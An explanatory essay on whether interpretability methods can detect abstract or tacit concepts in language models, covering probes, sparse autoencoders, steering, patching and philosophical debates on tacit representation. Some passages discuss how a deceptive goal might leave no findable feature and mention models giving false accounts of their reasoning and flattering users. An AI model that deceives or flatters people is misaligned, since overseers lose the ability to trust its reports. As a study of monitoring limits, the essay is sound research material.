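# Can interpretability methods find abstract concepts that have no concrete activation pattern?

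## What counts as an abstract concept, and how researchers look for one in a network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. In much of this work, researchers take a concept that people have a name for and look for a pattern of internal activity that appears only when the concept is relevant. This has worked very well for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is less clear whether it works for justice, a relation such as "next", or a goal that shows only in a system's behavior. The answer depends on what the methods measure and on what "abstract" means, which psychologists have debated for decades.

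### Activations and directions

Most of the networks in question are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one of the Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the geometry.

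Suppose a network reads the word "bridge" and produces the activation x = (2, 1, 0). We can write a fixed direction in the same space as an arrow of length one, such as w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To find how far the activation lies along this direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. No single entry of the activation determines this result. If the direction stands for bridges, then 2 is how strongly the activation represents a bridge. Another activation, (0.8, −0.6, 5), contains a much larger number, but its result along the same direction is 0.48 − 0.48 + 0 = 0.

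Early work looked at single entries, or neurons, but one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A popular but not established explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore became interested in directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak form (some concepts work this way) from a strong one (all of them do), and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

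The same survey defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across different contexts. A concept need not be visible, or even have a name in any human language, to meet this definition. A feature is a direction or unit in the network that some method has picked out and that researchers propose as standing for a concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the feature should change what the network does.

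### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier. The researcher collects some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, records the network's activation on each, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a direction learned from the labelled examples, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score means "present". With the bridge direction above and b = −1, the activation (2, 1, 0) scores 1 and counts as a bridge, while (0.8, −0.6, 5) scores −1 and does not.

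Researchers evaluate a probe by its accuracy on examples it did not see in training. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information correlated with the concept, but not whether the network uses that information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as a main limitation of probing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which other experiments must then confirm.

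A probe can also seem to find a concept that isn't there. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a test on representations that did not contain the concept. When the concept's labels were uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probe correctly scored about 50%, which is chance. Its accuracy rose as the correlation did, although the concept was still missing. When this happens in ordinary text, the probe is often detecting a surface cue, meaning a word, format or topic that tends to accompany the concept.

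Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. Labelled examples supply only a sample of the extension, and many meanings fit the same sample. For example, where people see an aeroplane in a photograph, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The problem is presumably worse for a concept like justice, since texts about justice also tend to be about judges.

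Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries each time. It has two halves. The encoder works out how much of each dictionary entry i to use:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions dᵢ in those amounts, plus a constant c:

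x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts everything to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes use of the dictionary, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the toy case, suppose c is zero and the dictionary has a dozen entries, including (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Twice the first of these entries plus the second gives exactly (2, 1, 0), and the other ten entries have coefficients of zero.

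Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at scale on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An SAE gives each feature a direction but no name, so a person or, more often, another language model has to read the texts on which the feature is most active and propose a label. Templeton and colleagues then checked whether the concept is present when the feature is active, which they call specificity, and whether changing the feature affects the output in the way the label implies.

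Probes and SAEs thus suit different questions. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce one as output. A probe requires the researcher to know what to look for, while an SAE may find concepts the researcher didn't expect but may also miss others. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working entries before it gets its own feature.

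Both of these methods read activations. The other two change them. Steering adds a vector v to the activation while the network is running:

x̃ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on texts that show some behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. Adding three units of the bridge direction to (2, 1, 0) gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), and the amount of bridge goes from 2 to 5. Researchers can also set an SAE feature to a chosen value, which has much the same effect. When the Anthropic team held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. If steering changes the output in a way that matches the label, that is evidence of causal influence, which no probe can supply by itself. However, Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may disturb several features at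 once, or produce its result by a route that the network would not normally take.

In activation patching, researchers overwrite some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the information was somewhere else. Researchers don't have to name a direction in advance, but they do need two inputs that differ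 in the concept and in as little else as possible.

### Abstract and concrete words

Psychologists mostly study abstractness by asking people about words. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2013) reports average ratings for 39,954 words and two-word expressions, collected online from more than four thousand people on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In the instructions for raters, a word was concrete if people could experience its meaning directly through the senses or action, and abstract if they needed other words to explain it. For example, you can explain "couch" by pointing at a couch, but there is no such demonstration for "justice", the example used in the instructions.

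Some of the averages seem sensible, such as 1.41 for "equality", 1.71 for "religion" and 4.17 for "sailing". Others seem odd if the scale measures experience. "Deafening" also got 1.41, although it describes a sound, and "loving" got only 1.73, although more of the raters have probably loved someone than have sailed. Brysbaert and colleagues concluded that people had relied largely on sight and touch, even though the instructions told them to consider all the senses. The ratings also form two peaks, one towards each end of the scale, which some researchers take as a sign that abstract and concrete words differ in kind and not by degree.

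Imageability, a related measure, is how easily a word brings to mind a mental picture or other sensory experience. Allan Paivio and colleagues introduced it in 1968, with "apple" as the easy example and "fact" as the hard one, and found that it had a correlation of 0.83 with concreteness across 925 words. The main exception is words for feelings, which score much higher on imageability than on concreteness. In *Measuring inconsistencies can lead you forward*, Dellantonio, Mulatti and colleagues (2014) suggest this is because these words evoke sensations from inside the body.

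"Abstract" is also commonly used to mean "general", which has nothing to do with the senses. "Vehicle" is more general than "bicycle", but vehicles are no harder to see. *On abstraction* argues that researchers often conflate the two meanings. *The body and the fading away of abstract concepts and words*, which deals with sign language, adds that abstract words often refer to relations between things rather than to single objects. The word "concept" is also problematic. Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024), in *What we mean when we say semantic*, assembled 52 scholars to agree on definitions of 17 terms, including "concept" and "abstractness", and they cite the philosopher Edouard Machery's view that using the word "concept" may damage psychological theories.

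### Four meanings of "no concrete activation pattern"

The fact that justice has no sensory image doesn't imply that it has no pattern in the network. Concreteness ratings are about people's senses, whereas a network that learns from text receives both "chair" and "justice" as tokens. Saying that a concept has no concrete activation pattern could mean at least four things, and the chances of finding the concept differ a good deal among them.

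Sense 1 is the psychologists' sense: the concept has no sensory image. All of the methods above could in principle find such a concept, for example justice. A probe would need labelled texts about justice and a check that it isn't just detecting mentions of judges. An SAE would need the idea to be common enough in its training data. Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 showed that the lack of an image does not by itself prevent a concept from being found. As well as features for bridges, cities and people, Templeton and colleagues found one that they labelled "inner conflict". They measured which other features pointed in similar directions. According to Anthropic's own announcement, these neighbours included features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for opposing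 principles and legal conflict, and further from those for guilt and reluctance.

So a concept that nobody can see or touch may well have a direction. But finding related features nearby is weaker evidence than the team had for the bridge feature. They scored specificity in detail for only four features, chosen because they were straightforward to interpret. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present, and noted that this gets harder as features become more abstract. A feature labelled "inner conflict" might respond to every case of inner conflict or only to certain ways of writing about it.

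In sense 2, the concept is relational and has no fixed wording. For example, "next" holds between Monday and Tuesday, between 7 and 8, and between one runner in a queue and the one behind, but these pairs share no word or topic. Researchers look for invariance, meaning that the internal pattern stays the same when the wording, language or format changes but the concept does not. Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet come close. Some were active at particular positions in a list, whether the list held numbers, letters or first names. Another feature responded to a misspelled variable in three programming languages, and also to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When researchers forced its activation up on correct code, the model produced an error message. Another feature responded to functions that add. It was active on a function called "bar" if "bar" performed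 addition or called another function that did, but not if "bar" multiplied.

Probes can look for relations provided that the test examples use wordings that the training examples did not. Patching also suits relations, because the experimenter can build two prompts that share their words and differ in how the words relate. But a relation may depend on two positions jointly, and experimenters usually patch one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this limitation in an idealised setting where the output is a cubic polynomial in the activations at several sites. Patching sites singly cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class of functions with two sites, and 71.4% with five. The two-site figure matches a simple count, since a cubic in two variables has ten terms and three of them multiply one variable by the other.

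In sense 3, each instance of the concept has an activation pattern, but no single direction covers them all. For example, if the instances form a ring with everything else in the middle, any straight cut that puts the whole ring on one side puts the middle there too. Barez and colleagues report evidence of concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several separate parts of the activation space. Errors in code may be spread over separate parts, since Templeton and colleagues suspected that their error feature was one of many, each for a different sort of mistake.

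A single linear probe is the wrong tool for finding such a concept. A more flexible, nonlinear probe could succeed, but it may do so by computing the concept itself from simpler information in the activation. An SAE would tend to return the pieces as separate features, and a researcher would have to notice that they belong together. The information can still be present without a dedicated feature. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Patching is less affected by this problem because it moves a whole activation, not just the part along one direction.

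In sense 4, the hardest case, the concept is tacit. It shows in how the whole system behaves, but no separate internal state represents it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this possibility long before language models. A chatbot might end its answers with a question, leave small points unresolved and always suggest another topic. Someone watching could correctly say that it works to keep people talking. Yet each habit might have its own cause, and the network might have no explicit representation of "keep them talking", meaning a distinct state that other parts of the system use. In interpretability research, Barez and colleagues cite the suggestion that some features may never exist as represented objects and may instead emerge from the way circuits run.

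If a concept is tacit in this sense, probes and SAEs have nothing to find. Steering and patching might still locate the separate habits, and behavioural tests would reveal the goal, but no single activation would contain it. In practice, the results can look the same as in the other cases. A probe for "keep them talking" might do well by detecting chatty topics. Nor would the failure of every probe prove that the concept is absent, as Barez and colleagues warn, because the researcher may have tried the wrong layer or used a linear probe on a concept represented as a ring. SAEs can also miss concepts that a model has, since Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs that had no features in the largest dictionary.

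## Philosophical arguments that a system can act on a concept it nowhere represents

The idea of a tacit goal comes from a dispute about human minds. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1975 book *The Language of Thought* argues that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. On this view, someone who believes that snow is white has an inner sentence with that meaning, which helps cause what they say and do. If the same held for neural networks, every belief or goal would have its own internal state, and a good enough method could find it. Dennett disagreed in a review of the book, and his best-known counterexample is a chess program.

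### The chess program and its queen

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", a chapter of *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) describes how the designer of one chess program criticized a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but according to Dennett none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other things.

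The anecdote leaves out how the program worked, which determines whether the goal was explicitly represented. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, went through the possibilities. The least interesting is that the code contains a general rule, such as "in these circumstances, set the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece". The code never mentions queens, but early in a game the queen is the highest-rated piece, so the running program sets the goal of deploying the queen. The goal is then explicit while the program runs, though someone who looked only at the code would miss it. In a neural network, the closest equivalent to the code is the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, and the closest equivalent to the running program is the activations. Methods that read activations would therefore have a fair chance of finding a goal of this kind.

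Suppose a chess program considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and moves on to the next piece only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make with minor pieces early in the game, so it rejects those pieces and reaches the queen much too soon. No part of the program represents early queen moves as a goal, but its having reached the queen carries the information that no lesser piece had an acceptable move. Cummins calls this control-implicit information, and compares it to a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. If that program is checking capacitors, the power supply must be fine, whether or not the program has recorded this anywhere.

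The tendency could also depend on the opponent. Perhaps the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this to driving directions that list only left turns, right turns and a parked car. The directions lead to a particular house without giving its location, and would lead somewhere else in another town.

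Finally, the code might contain the instruction to bring out the queen early. Cummins argues that even then the program doesn't believe that it should. It executes the rule roughly as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The rule isn't a belief because the program can't use it as a premise in further reasoning or revise it in light of evidence.

In the version of the program that works through its pieces in order, a probe could learn to predict queen moves from the program's position in the queue. The probe would score well, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the program has a "deploy the queen" goal. In the version that depends on good opponents, tests against weak players might show no tendency to deploy the queen.

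It is also debatable whether the queen example involves a goal. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, proposes that a system tacitly desires an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing that outcome about and no internal state has the function of calling for it. A fungus that strangles roundworms with a small loop would qualify. Planets would not tacitly know the laws of planetary motion, because their orbits have no function. Chandler thinks the chess program wants to bring its queen out early, but this assumes that someone designed it to do that, whereas the rival designer was describing a flaw. If bringing the queen out early is a side effect, the program has no such desire by Chandler's test, even if the description predicts its play well.

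### Why some knowledge has to be tacit

Dennett also made an argument that doesn't depend on how any particular chess program worked. Suppose a player works out where a knight can go by consulting an inner picture of the board and an inner statement of the rule. Something still has to read the picture and apply the rule. If that requires another inner statement about how to apply rules, something has to read that one too. The chain can end only in a mechanism that works correctly without consulting any inner picture or statement.

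In *Brainstorms*, Dennett gives a version of this regress that concerns the reader of a representation. Something is a representation only if it represents something to someone or for some purpose. If the user of an inner representation is a little person in the head who understands it, the theory assumes the understanding it was meant to explain. Dennett thought computers showed how to avoid this. A command inside a computer works because of the switching it sets off, and no one inside has to understand it. Fodor could accept this as well, so the regress counts against the idea that everything a system knows is stored as inner symbols, but not against inner symbols as such.

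Dennett's 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation" distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation, and Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains them with examples. A system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical item with that meaning and has some means of reading it. It represents something implicitly if that thing follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A pocket calculator is an example of tacit representation. It answers 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 because engineers wired its circuits to produce the right answers, not because it looks up the sum in a list or consults a rule of arithmetic.

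A calculator with a stored table of sums would represent those sums explicitly, but from the outside it could be indistinguishable from a calculator without one. This is one reason to think that we have to look inside a system, and not just at its behaviour, to tell whether it represents something explicitly.

Philosophers disagree about whether the calculator's wiring counts as a representation. Spitzer argues that it does, because it carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of doing so. Cummins's rubber band example suggests that it does not. Dennett admitted, in a passage Chandler quotes, that he had given "tacit" only an "impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had pointed at examples. Both sides accept that the calculator contains no separate item for a researcher to find and label "2 + 2 = 4", which matters more for interpretability than whether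 the wiring is called a representation.

The regress argument is strong, but it shows only that every system must have some tacit know-how, which it does not represent explicitly. This could be as simple as how to add two numbers, with all of the system's goals and beliefs represented explicitly. The argument alone therefore gives no reason to expect that a goal such as deceiving users would be tacit.

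### Fodor's case for explicit representation

Fodor also gave positive arguments for mental representation. He argued that an agent who weighs up what to do has to represent the options, estimate what each would lead to and rank the results. Because options can be endlessly complicated, the agent needs a system that can build new representations out of old parts, as a language does. Fodor also held that people acquire concepts by forming and testing hypotheses, and that a hypothesis has to be in some definite form. The form seems to matter, because it is easier to take the spades out of a deck of cards than to leave in all the cards that are not spades, although the two instructions have the same result.

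Dennett accepted that something rather like a representation must lie behind the card result, but he doubted that the argument would generalize. A diving bell settles at a certain depth through smaller and smaller corrections, presumably without computing anything. A fish also keeps to a certain depth, and it is not obvious that the fish does anything different in kind. Similarly, a hamster's choices might fit a mathematical theory of rational decision without any of the theory's formulas being represented in the hamster.

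People also have beliefs they have never had occasion to think about. Most believe, for example, that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. Dennett considered it implausible that they had stored this sentence as children or had already worked it out from other things they knew. Chandler reports that Fodor later accepted that people can have such beliefs, in the sense of being disposed to reach them, but denied that these beliefs explain behaviour until they become explicit.

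In 1987, Fodor gave a general reply that divided the cases into core and derivative ones. People called all sorts of wet stuff "water" until chemists found that H₂O was responsible for the properties people cared about. Similarly, Fodor argued, talk of beliefs and desires explains behaviour only where an inner state with the right content helps to cause it. Chandler quotes the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". On this account, the remark about the queen may help predict what the program does, but it does not explain why the program brings its queen out.

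Fodor and Dennett differed most deeply over what gives a state its meaning. *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (Dennett, 1988) describes Fodor's position, which Fodor called Intentional Realism, as the view that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents that help cause behaviour. Dennett held that a state's content depends on its function. *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) illustrates the disagreement with a frog. Suppose everything about the frog's way of life supports the conclusion that it believes one thing. Fodor's kind of realist has to allow that the frog might in fact believe something else. Dennett denies that this is possible, because he thinks there is no further fact about what the frog believes.

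For interpretability, Fodor's argument from considered action is probably the more important one. A few fixed habits are enough to make a chess program bring its queen out early, but it is harder to see how habits alone could keep a system pursuing the same goal when its usual route is blocked and it has to find another. The more flexibly a system pursues a goal, the more reason there is to expect an internal state that represents that goal. Dennett wrote that explicit representations may well turn out to be necessary for cognition, and objected only to treating this as true by definition. None of his examples was a network trained on data.

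### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, applied Dennett's argument to sparse autoencoders. He argued against what he called the strong feature hypothesis, a view he thought many researchers relied on but few had stated. It combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all of a network's representations are directions, with monosemanticity, the claim that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand on its own. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what a network computes.

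The claims are independent, because a network could compute entirely with directions that mean nothing to humans. Smith therefore used "atom" for a direction and kept "feature" for the thing it might stand for. He accepted the weak form of the linear hypothesis, since researchers had found many directions that do seem to represent something, but he argued that no number of such examples shows that everything works this way.

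Monosemanticity is less straightforward than it sounds. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem like simple concepts, and it is unclear whether a network should have one direction for dogs in general, one for each breed, or both. Smith gives the example of a network that handles three colours and three shapes. It needs only six directions, which it can combine, but a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The nine features look more detailed but describe the network less well. In the extreme, a big enough dictionary could have an entry for every item of training data. Finding more features therefore does not by itself show that researchers are getting closer to a complete description.

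Other directions might have a clear function and still be hard to label. A computer program that repeats a step often keeps a count of the repetitions, which is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network kept such a count, researchers who tried to label it by reading the texts that activate it most would probably fail, because they would first have to understand the procedure. Smith had seen a milder case in small language models, where certain features helped to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical circuit, but the texts that activated them most suggested a narrower meaning. The loop counter is hypothetical, but Smith argued that nobody had shown that networks lack such directions, and that the usual way of scoring features would count them as failures.

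Smith then moved from atoms that are hard to interpret to the tacit case, where there may be no atom. Like the calculator, a network might produce the right answer through a collection of circuits. Researchers have taken gaps such as the missing London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary to mean that many features remain undiscovered, but that follows only if a network has to devote a feature to each thing it knows.

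Smith's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network estimates how good a position is, and those estimates reveal some of AlphaZero's knowledge. But suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the higher expected value. The preference appears somewhere, since the program has to choose, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

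Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous, a strategy known as enumerative safety. Smith compares this with trying to understand a bacterium, which behaves as though it aimed to leave as many descendants as possible. Many separate mechanisms produce this behavior, and no part of the bacterium represents the aim. If a model's goal were like that, a complete list of its features would not contain it. Failing to find a feature for deception would therefore not prove that the model doesn't deceive, although finding one would still be informative.

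This conclusion requires only that tacit goals be possible, so it holds even if some of the examples are weak. AlphaZero is one of the weaker ones, because people wrote its search procedure, which runs outside the neural network and calls it repeatedly. The search also represents each position it considers, much as Fodor's argument would lead one to expect. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. His essay doesn't establish whether training tends to produce tacit goals, and experiments on networks trained to play chess provide more direct evidence on that question.

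### Smith's second thoughts and his readers' objections

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that a better title would have said that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He had hedged partly to avoid announcing that sparse autoencoders were doomed. He now thought the regress had probably always been fatal to any version that included monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, the feature's understanding of the concept still has to be explained. He thought the claim about atoms was easier to defend without the assumption that people can interpret them, but he was still sceptical of it. He still saw sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration, as long as nobody mistook their output for the model's true variables.

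The regress may not justify that much confidence. A defender could reply, as Dennett did for computers, that a feature doesn't have to understand anything. Its meaning would come from what activates it and how later layers use it. On this account, a list of labels is not a full explanation. For example, being told that a model recognizes Arabic "with an Arabic feature" tells us very little unless we also know whether the feature responds to the alphabet or the grammar. But every concept could still have a feature, and ruling that out would require evidence from actual networks.

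Several of Smith's readers asked what evidence against the strong linear hypothesis would look like. One thought that existing techniques could not tell whether the hypothesis is false or is true but involves directions people cannot interpret. Another wondered whether any experiment could do so even in principle, given how loosely researchers define a feature. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function in the network but is not a single direction would count against the hypothesis. He thought researchers had already found one, in features that need more than one dimension. But he conceded that a defender could always widen the definition of "feature" to include the exception, which he called a common move. He also agreed that the linear claim is difficult to test by itself.

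Smith suggested that if a network has a definite set of true features, large enough sparse autoencoders should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change when they reach the right size. He knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. This is some evidence against the stronger versions of the hypothesis, though the cause could also be a defect in the autoencoders.

Another reader tested steering on a large scale and found that many concepts did not steer well. The reader took this as weak evidence that networks do not represent those concepts linearly, but admitted that the inference was far from rigorous. A steering vector can also fail because the researcher derived it badly. Another suggestion was to use statistical query dimension, a formal measure from learning theory, to separate explicit from tacit representation. Smith objected that it measures how difficult a task is, whereas the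 distinction concerns how a particular system performs the task. For example, a system can rank chess moves with a rule, a search or a neural network, but the task is the same. No one in the discussion offered a formal criterion that avoided this problem.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Even if Smith was wrong and every concept had its own feature, Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a list of the active concepts would leave out most of what people want to know. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". These are different propositions, the kind of thing a whole sentence expresses. Including negation in the list would distinguish these two, but the list still would not distinguish "humans kill robots" from "robots kill humans", which contain the same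 concepts.

Identifying a proposition is also not enough, because a system might believe that a war has started or want one to start. Chalmers calls belief and desire attitudes to a proposition, and proposes that researchers aim to produce a log of a system's attitudes over time. For a chess player, part of the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The program in Dennett's story would be a good test because it is unclear whether its log should include an entry about getting the queen out early. Someone has to decide this before judging whether a method has missed it.

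Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which philosophers call occurrent, from dispositional ones. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the belief is not active. In a neural network, activations would carry the occurrent attitudes and weights would carry the dispositional ones. Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations, so they can detect only what is active on a given run. A model that would lie about its training if asked may have no active state related to lying while it is helping with a recipe.

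This is a different problem from tacit representation, although a search may find nothing in either case. A dispositional belief may become explicit and active when the subject comes up, so a researcher could find it with the right question, whereas a tacit goal might never become explicit under any question. No log could include every dispositional attitude, because anyone who believes that it is raining is arguably also disposed to believe that either it is raining or zebras wear overcoats, and so on without end. Chalmers therefore suggests restricting the log to active attitudes or to the most significant ones.

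Probes usually detect concepts, such as "cat", but researchers can also train them on propositions. In work that Chalmers discusses, researchers used a probe to determine from a network's activations whether a key was in a chest in a small invented world. However, each proposition needs its own probe, and researchers must know whether the proposition is true to train it. This is easy in an invented world but much harder in most realistic cases. It also isn't obvious how to train a probe for a goal without some independent way to know the system's goals.

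Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes an internal state represent something. The information account says that a state represents cats because cats cause it, and the use account says that it represents cats because it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Chalmers notes that the information account works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition or democracy. He says the use account handles these better but often leaves it unclear exactly what the state represents. Probes rely on information, so if this is right, the evidence they provide is weakest for concepts that lack a sensory image. Interventions such as steering therefore matter more for those concepts than for concrete ones like bridges.

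Chalmers thinks that sparse autoencoders, which don't need a list of concepts in advance, could provide a running log of active concepts. A few features may stand for whole propositions, but he considers it out of the question that every proposition has its own feature, and there was no clear evidence that the method picks out attitudes such as goals. He also notes that a feature named after a trait may not represent the concept of that trait. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. But a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a trait of the model and not anything that the model represents.

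Chalmers points out that models often give false accounts of why they reached an answer, so their written reasoning is not a reliable log of how they reached it, even though it is already in sentences. Newer methods try to avoid this problem by translating the model's activations into sentences.

Unlike Fodor, Chalmers allows that a system can have beliefs and goals without an architecture built around them. He accepts that, in a loose sense, a thermostat represents a temperature of 60 degrees and aims at 70. His argument does not show that language models fail to combine concepts into propositions. He describes work from 2024 in which Feng and colleagues trained one probe to detect names, another to detect countries and a third to detect which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The network apparently encoded the link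 between the two concepts in a part of its activation space that a probe could read.

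## Mathematical limits on probes and sparse autoencoders

The probes that linked Greg to Italy worked because the network had stored the link in a form a probe could read. A network doesn't have to do this. Its activations can determine whether a concept is present without containing a direction for it, as an example with two numbers shows.

### A concept with no direction

Suppose a network's activation is the pair (a, b), where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The concept "a and b are the same" is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the activation determines whether the concept is present.

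The average of the two "same" activations is (0, 0), and so is the average of the two "different" ones. The usual way to compute a steering vector is to subtract one average from the other. Here that gives (0, 0), so adding the vector to an activation doesn't change it.

A linear probe does little better. Its score is w₁a + w₂b + c, which should be positive in both "same" cases:

w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0

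Adding these two conditions gives c > 0. In the "different" cases the score should not be positive:

w₁ − w₂ + c ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

Adding these gives c ≤ 0, which is a contradiction, so no linear probe gets all four cases right. The most it can get right is three, for example with the score a + b − 1, which is positive only at (1, 1). A trained probe may do worse. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gives weights of zero, and the probe then assigns every case a 50% probability of being "same".

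Now suppose that a later layer adds the product ab as a third coordinate. The "same" activations become (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the "different" ones become (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). The averages are now (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and a probe that reads only the third coordinate is always right. The product is easy for a network to compute, because

ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

which takes just two units. The third coordinate adds no information, since the first two already determine it, but it puts the information in a form that a linear probe can use. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a layer doesn't present the concept in that form. The colour of a piece turned out to be a concept much like this in a network trained on the board game Othello.

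### Probes that can find anything

A more powerful probe with the two ReLU units above would get all four cases right. But it would do just as well on the raw inputs, so its success is not evidence that the network compares a with b. If an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe can find any concept that the input determines.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that causal experiments can also have this problem, which researchers had hoped they would avoid. The paper studies causal abstraction, which compares a network with an algorithm that has named steps. For example, an algorithm might first check whether a and b are the same, then use the result to choose an output. The researcher uses a form of activation patching to swap only the part of the activation that holds "same", and checks whether the network's output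 changes as the algorithm's would. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted output.

Since "same" may not be stored in particular neurons, the researcher first trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The researcher makes the swap in those coordinates and then converts the result back. Most researchers had used linear maps, which amount to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

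Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as is true of texts.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.
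- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild, although some have known exceptions. Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a distinct activation. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the input, compute the algorithm's step and, after the swap, select an activation that leads to the required output. The alignment is then perfect because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

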